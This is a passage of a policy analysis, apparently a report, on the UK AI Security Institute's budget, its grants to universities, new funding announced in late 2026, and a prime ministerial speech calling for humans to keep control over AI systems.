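| Turing AI Fellowships, 2026 | 20 researchers, mostly from outside AI | To advance AI and speed up its adoption |

Only the doctoral centres included responsibility or trust in their official purpose. The later schemes focused more on employers, industries and adoption, which fits the government's turn towards growth after July 2024.

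But supplying industry was already an aim in 2019, when the government started a scheme that used companies' money to pay for master's places and work placements in AI. The UK government's *IMAI Evaluation Report* gives the scheme's aims as more "applied training" and a smaller skills gap, which also describes the Spärck scholarships fairly well. UKRI's 2023 call for doctoral centres also encouraged bids on raising business productivity.

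Ministers have also recently put more emphasis on research. In July 2026, the UK government renamed the scheme's web page, *TechExpert* (2026), "TechFirst PhD Support". The revised text presents the scheme as a way to make doctoral study affordable and to create "routes back into research" for people who already work in industry.

The bigger change has been a shift in new funding away from four-year doctorates. In 2023 it paid for hundreds of them, with one of the 12 centres devoted to safety. Since the action plan, it has mostly paid for one-year degrees, higher stipends and fellowships for people from other subjects, though UKRI's two fundamental AI labs will also train some doctoral students.

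Many employers may not need to wait for PhD graduates, because people without doctorates can install and adapt existing AI tools. In the UK government's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report*, 28 per cent of organisations said that shortages of technical skills had affected their business goals, and apprentices rose from 3 per cent of AI hires in 2020 to 19 per cent in 2025.

In adverts for its model transparency team, AISI asked for people with "a strong track record of high-quality research" in technical AI safety or related fields, and mentioned that its staff included former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Building such a record usually takes several years of research at a university or an AI company, which is more than a one-year master's and a work placement can provide. If the government wants AISI to rely less on recruits from the companies whose models it tests, it will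 need more people with doctorates in AI safety as well as more master's students.

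## How much of the AI Security Institute's budget is spent at universities?

Universities train the researchers AISI wants to hire but receive only a small part of its budget. A rough estimate of British universities' share is 6 per cent over the two financial years from April 2025, though it could be anywhere from 3 to 11 per cent. The range is wide because neither AISI nor ministers have announced how much of the grant money went to British universities.

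### A cut, then a flat budget

In the June 2025 Spending Review, the government gave AISI £240 million. DSIT (2025) reported that October that AISI would receive £60 million a year for four years, from 2026–27 to 2029–30. DSIT said the money was "to maintain current operations", so ministers had not funded the growth that Clifford recommended in the action plan. Of the nine bodies and programmes DSIT listed, only AISI had the same budget every year. If inflation were 2 per cent a year, its £60 million in 2029–30 would buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026–27. ARIA's budget was to rise from £220 million to £400 million over the same period.

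AISI's budget was also cut at the start of the four years. DSIT (2026) told Parliament in a memorandum that the £60 million for 2026–27 was £9 million, or 13 per cent, less than the previous year's final budget. That final budget must therefore have been about £69 million, compared with the £66 million DSIT originally allocated for 2025–26. The £66 million a year on AISI's website matches only that original allocation.

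| Amount | Period | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million | 2025–26 | Original budget |
| About £69 million | 2025–26 | Final budget |
| £60 million | 2026–27 | Budget, and the first year of the £240 million |
| £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Spending Review settlement |
| £120 million | Not stated | Extra money announced in October 2026 |

None of these figures is actual spending. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 divides the department's spending among broad areas, with no separate line for AISI. DSIT's AI group spent £21.3 million less capital than planned, but DSIT attributed this to a supercomputer project, so AISI probably spent close to its £69 million. The figures also cover only research and development, and DSIT may have paid some of AISI's office costs from another budget.

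### From the budget to a British university

AISI has paid for outside research mainly through the systemic safety grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. Most of the payments should fall in 2025–26 and 2026–27, when its budgets total about £129 million, excluding the October money.

The 20 systemic grants total about £4 million (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*), and the Challenge Fund had £5 million. AISI's spending on the Alignment Project is harder to estimate because AISI is one of three British public bodies that together are paying at most about £21 million. The low, middle and high estimates below assume that AISI is paying £5 million, £10 million and £20 million respectively.

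Estimating British universities' share takes more guesswork:

- **Systemic grants:** 50, 70 or 85 per cent. Seventeen of the 20 teams included a university, and British organisations led them all, but some universities shared the money with partners.
- **Challenge Fund:** 20, 40 or 60 per cent. Foreign universities and non-profits could also win.
- **Alignment Project:** 10, 25 or 40 per cent. Companies and independent teams could apply as well as universities, from anywhere in the world.

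| £ million, April 2025 to March 2027 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Challenge Fund | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AISI's part of the Alignment Project | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **All grants** | **14** | **19** | **29** |
| Share of AISI's £129 million | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| **Grants to British universities** | **3.5** | **7.3** | **14.4** |
| Share of AISI's £129 million | 3% | 6% | 11% |

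In the middle case, AISI spends 15% of its budget on research grants outside government. British universities receive 6% of the budget, or £7.3 million. That is about £3.7 million a year, slightly less than Responsible AI UK was due to receive in its lowest-funded year.

AISI says it has given "more than £15 million" in grants, which doesn't narrow the range much. AISI's part of the Alignment Project is probably near the low estimate if that figure covers all three schemes, and closer to the high estimate if it covers the Alignment Project alone.

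The estimate could be too high because AISI may not have awarded all of the Challenge Fund, some systemic grants may have started before April 2025, and DSIT promised to support the German alignment researchers for two years, which will probably run past March 2027. The estimate leaves out contracts with universities and payments for academics' time, which are not research grants but would raise the total reaching universities. Departments publish lists of their larger payments, and picking out AISI's could produce a better figure, though it would take time.

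Most of the budget stays with AISI or goes to its suppliers. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. At £200,000 each per year, the same generous guess as for the taskforce's researchers, 100 of them would cost £20 million, less than a third of the budget. Grants take another £9.5 million a year in the middle case, which leaves roughly £35 million for other staff, computing, contracts and offices.

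All three schemes had closed to new applicants by late 2026. AISI has said it expects to run more academic programmes, but unless it opens them, its grant spending will fall sharply after March 2027, however large its budget is.

### What the extra £120 million is for

The chancellor, John Healey, announced the additional £120 million on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury said the money would keep AISI "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks". AISI would test new AI systems to build a shared scientific understanding of them, and develop technical standards for reducing their risks.

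The Treasury's description doesn't specify the period the money covers, and AISI's annual budget depends heavily on that period. Spread over the three years from April 2027, the money would raise the budget from £60 million to £100 million a year, the amount Baroness Harding thought the institute was getting in 2023. The budget would be £90 million a year if the money were spread over four years from April 2026, and £120 million a year if it were spread over two years. If AISI gets all of the money by March 2030, its four-year total will rise by half, to £360 million.

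The Treasury's description of AISI's £120 million does not mention universities or grants, although the same package specifies when other money is for outsiders. A new National Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security innovators. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) also lists £60 million for buying research and development through the Sovereign AI programme and £18 million for a chip design academy. The Treasury has therefore probably not reserved any of AISI's money for academic grants, though AISI may still choose to spend some of it that way.

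If AISI divided the new money as in the middle estimate, about £18 million would go to grants, including £7 million for British universities. Universities may well get less this time, since AISI's own staff mostly handle testing and standards.

Academics might gain more from the AI Biosecurity Lab, which Healey announced at the same time. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says this independent non-profit will work with academic institutions, but not how much it will pay them. The lab will also recruit technical staff from universities. Only £100 million of its "up to £300 million" in backing is public money. OpenAI and Anthropic are providing most of the rest as computing, access to models and technical support, which can't be used to pay postdoctoral researchers' wages.

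The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. This could limit the damage if somebody used AI to make a dangerous virus, but it doesn't test whether an AI model would help them make one.

### Burnham brings back "AI safety"

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, because people might not fully understand the results or be able to control them.

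AISI had helped persuade him. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had written to him about the growing risks, and he asked them to publish the letter that afternoon. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. He proposed four guardrails:

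- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of "bad actors".

The first is close to a definition of alignment and human oversight. Twenty-one months after Kyle took "Safety" out of AISI's name, the prime minister was promising to put AI safety "at the top of the G20 agenda". Kyle had also called loss of control catastrophic, but in a speech about security, while Burnham made it the main subject.

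The announcement included no new research funding. Burnham's office cited "another £500 million" from the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's £120 million is presumably part of this, so adding the two figures would count the £120 million twice. The office also mentioned £200 million from the last Spending Review. This is less than AISI's £240 million settlement, so it can't be the whole settlement and may be for something else.

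Burnham gave AISI the extra work of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offering independent testing to companies and expertise to other governments. The third guardrail could also create a role for academics, because professors are in some ways more independent of ministers and companies than government testers are. Someone would have to pay for the professors' time and get companies to give them access, but Burnham has not said who, as with the research network that countries promised to support at Bletchley.

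### Should AISI fund research at all?

Two weeks before Burnham spoke, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argued that AISI should concentrate on what only it could do. The paper called AISI's technical staff "its most critical asset" and gave "becoming a research funder" as an example of how AISI might overstretch them. AISI had already been awarding grants for more than a year and a half, so this may have been a warning against becoming a much larger funder.

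In September, the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished reviewing them. The companies restored access after 17 days, but no British law would have let AISI insist on it. In response, Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI could no longer count on early access and needed other ways to be useful. They suggested that it help British firms sell AI testing, set the requirements those firms would have to meet for sensitive work, and develop one or two ambitious research programmes with ARIA.

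ARIA is a sensible partner for this because it mainly funds research, and its budget over the next four years is about five times AISI's original settlement. AISI's £60 million for 2026–27 is less than 1 per cent of UKRI's budget, and UKRI employs people to run grant competitions, so it seems odd to ask scarce AI experts to run them.

The Alignment Project takes up some of AISI's staff time, though probably a modest amount. If AISI's researchers spent an hour on each of the project's 800 applications, then a day a week for four weeks helping each of the 101 shortlisted teams, the work would take about 500 working days. That is a little over two people's time for a year, in an organisation with more than 100 technical staff. The burden would be heavier for the alignment team, whose members would do most of the reading.

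Cavanaugh and Camilleri's suggestions would also take staff time. Setting requirements for a new industry may be no less work than choosing 60 research projects. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described growing calls for regulation, and new rules could add to the same staff's work if AISI had to help enforce them.

The 17 days without access are also a reason to fund outside research. AISI's testers need models that companies can withhold, but many academics work on models that anyone can download. If forty hospitals had built their assistants on one of these, a university could keep looking for hidden faults in it whatever Washington asked the companies to do. If a government spent its whole safety budget on testing unreleased models, much of that work could stop at once.

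Academics can also be blunter than AISI, which depends on the companies' goodwill and is now close to the prime minister. But few researchers like to criticise their funder, so other funders should pay for work that checks AISI itself.

Universities still couldn't replace AISI's testers, because AI companies are unlikely to show unreleased models to hundreds of professors. But the grants take up only 15 per cent of AISI's budget in the middle estimate, so cutting them would free little money for its other work and would remove some of the few public grants aimed at alignment.

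AISI has already had UKRI bodies assess grant applications, which answers most of the objection. According to AISI, EPSRC and Innovate UK, both part of UKRI, ran the assessment for the systemic safety grants, and AISI made the final choice. AISI announced the winners less than six months after the competition opened. The Alignment Project, where AISI's own staff did the first screening, took more than six months. Using UKRI therefore need not be slower, and it would give AISI's researchers more time for testing.

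Two departments would now have to cooperate to repeat this, because Burnham's reorganisation separated AISI from UKRI. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, expected the changes to take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", and asked for reassurance that AISI would not lose momentum. The minister, Ruth Anderson, confirmed UKRI's £9.22 billion budget but, in Computer Weekly's account, gave no figure for AISI.
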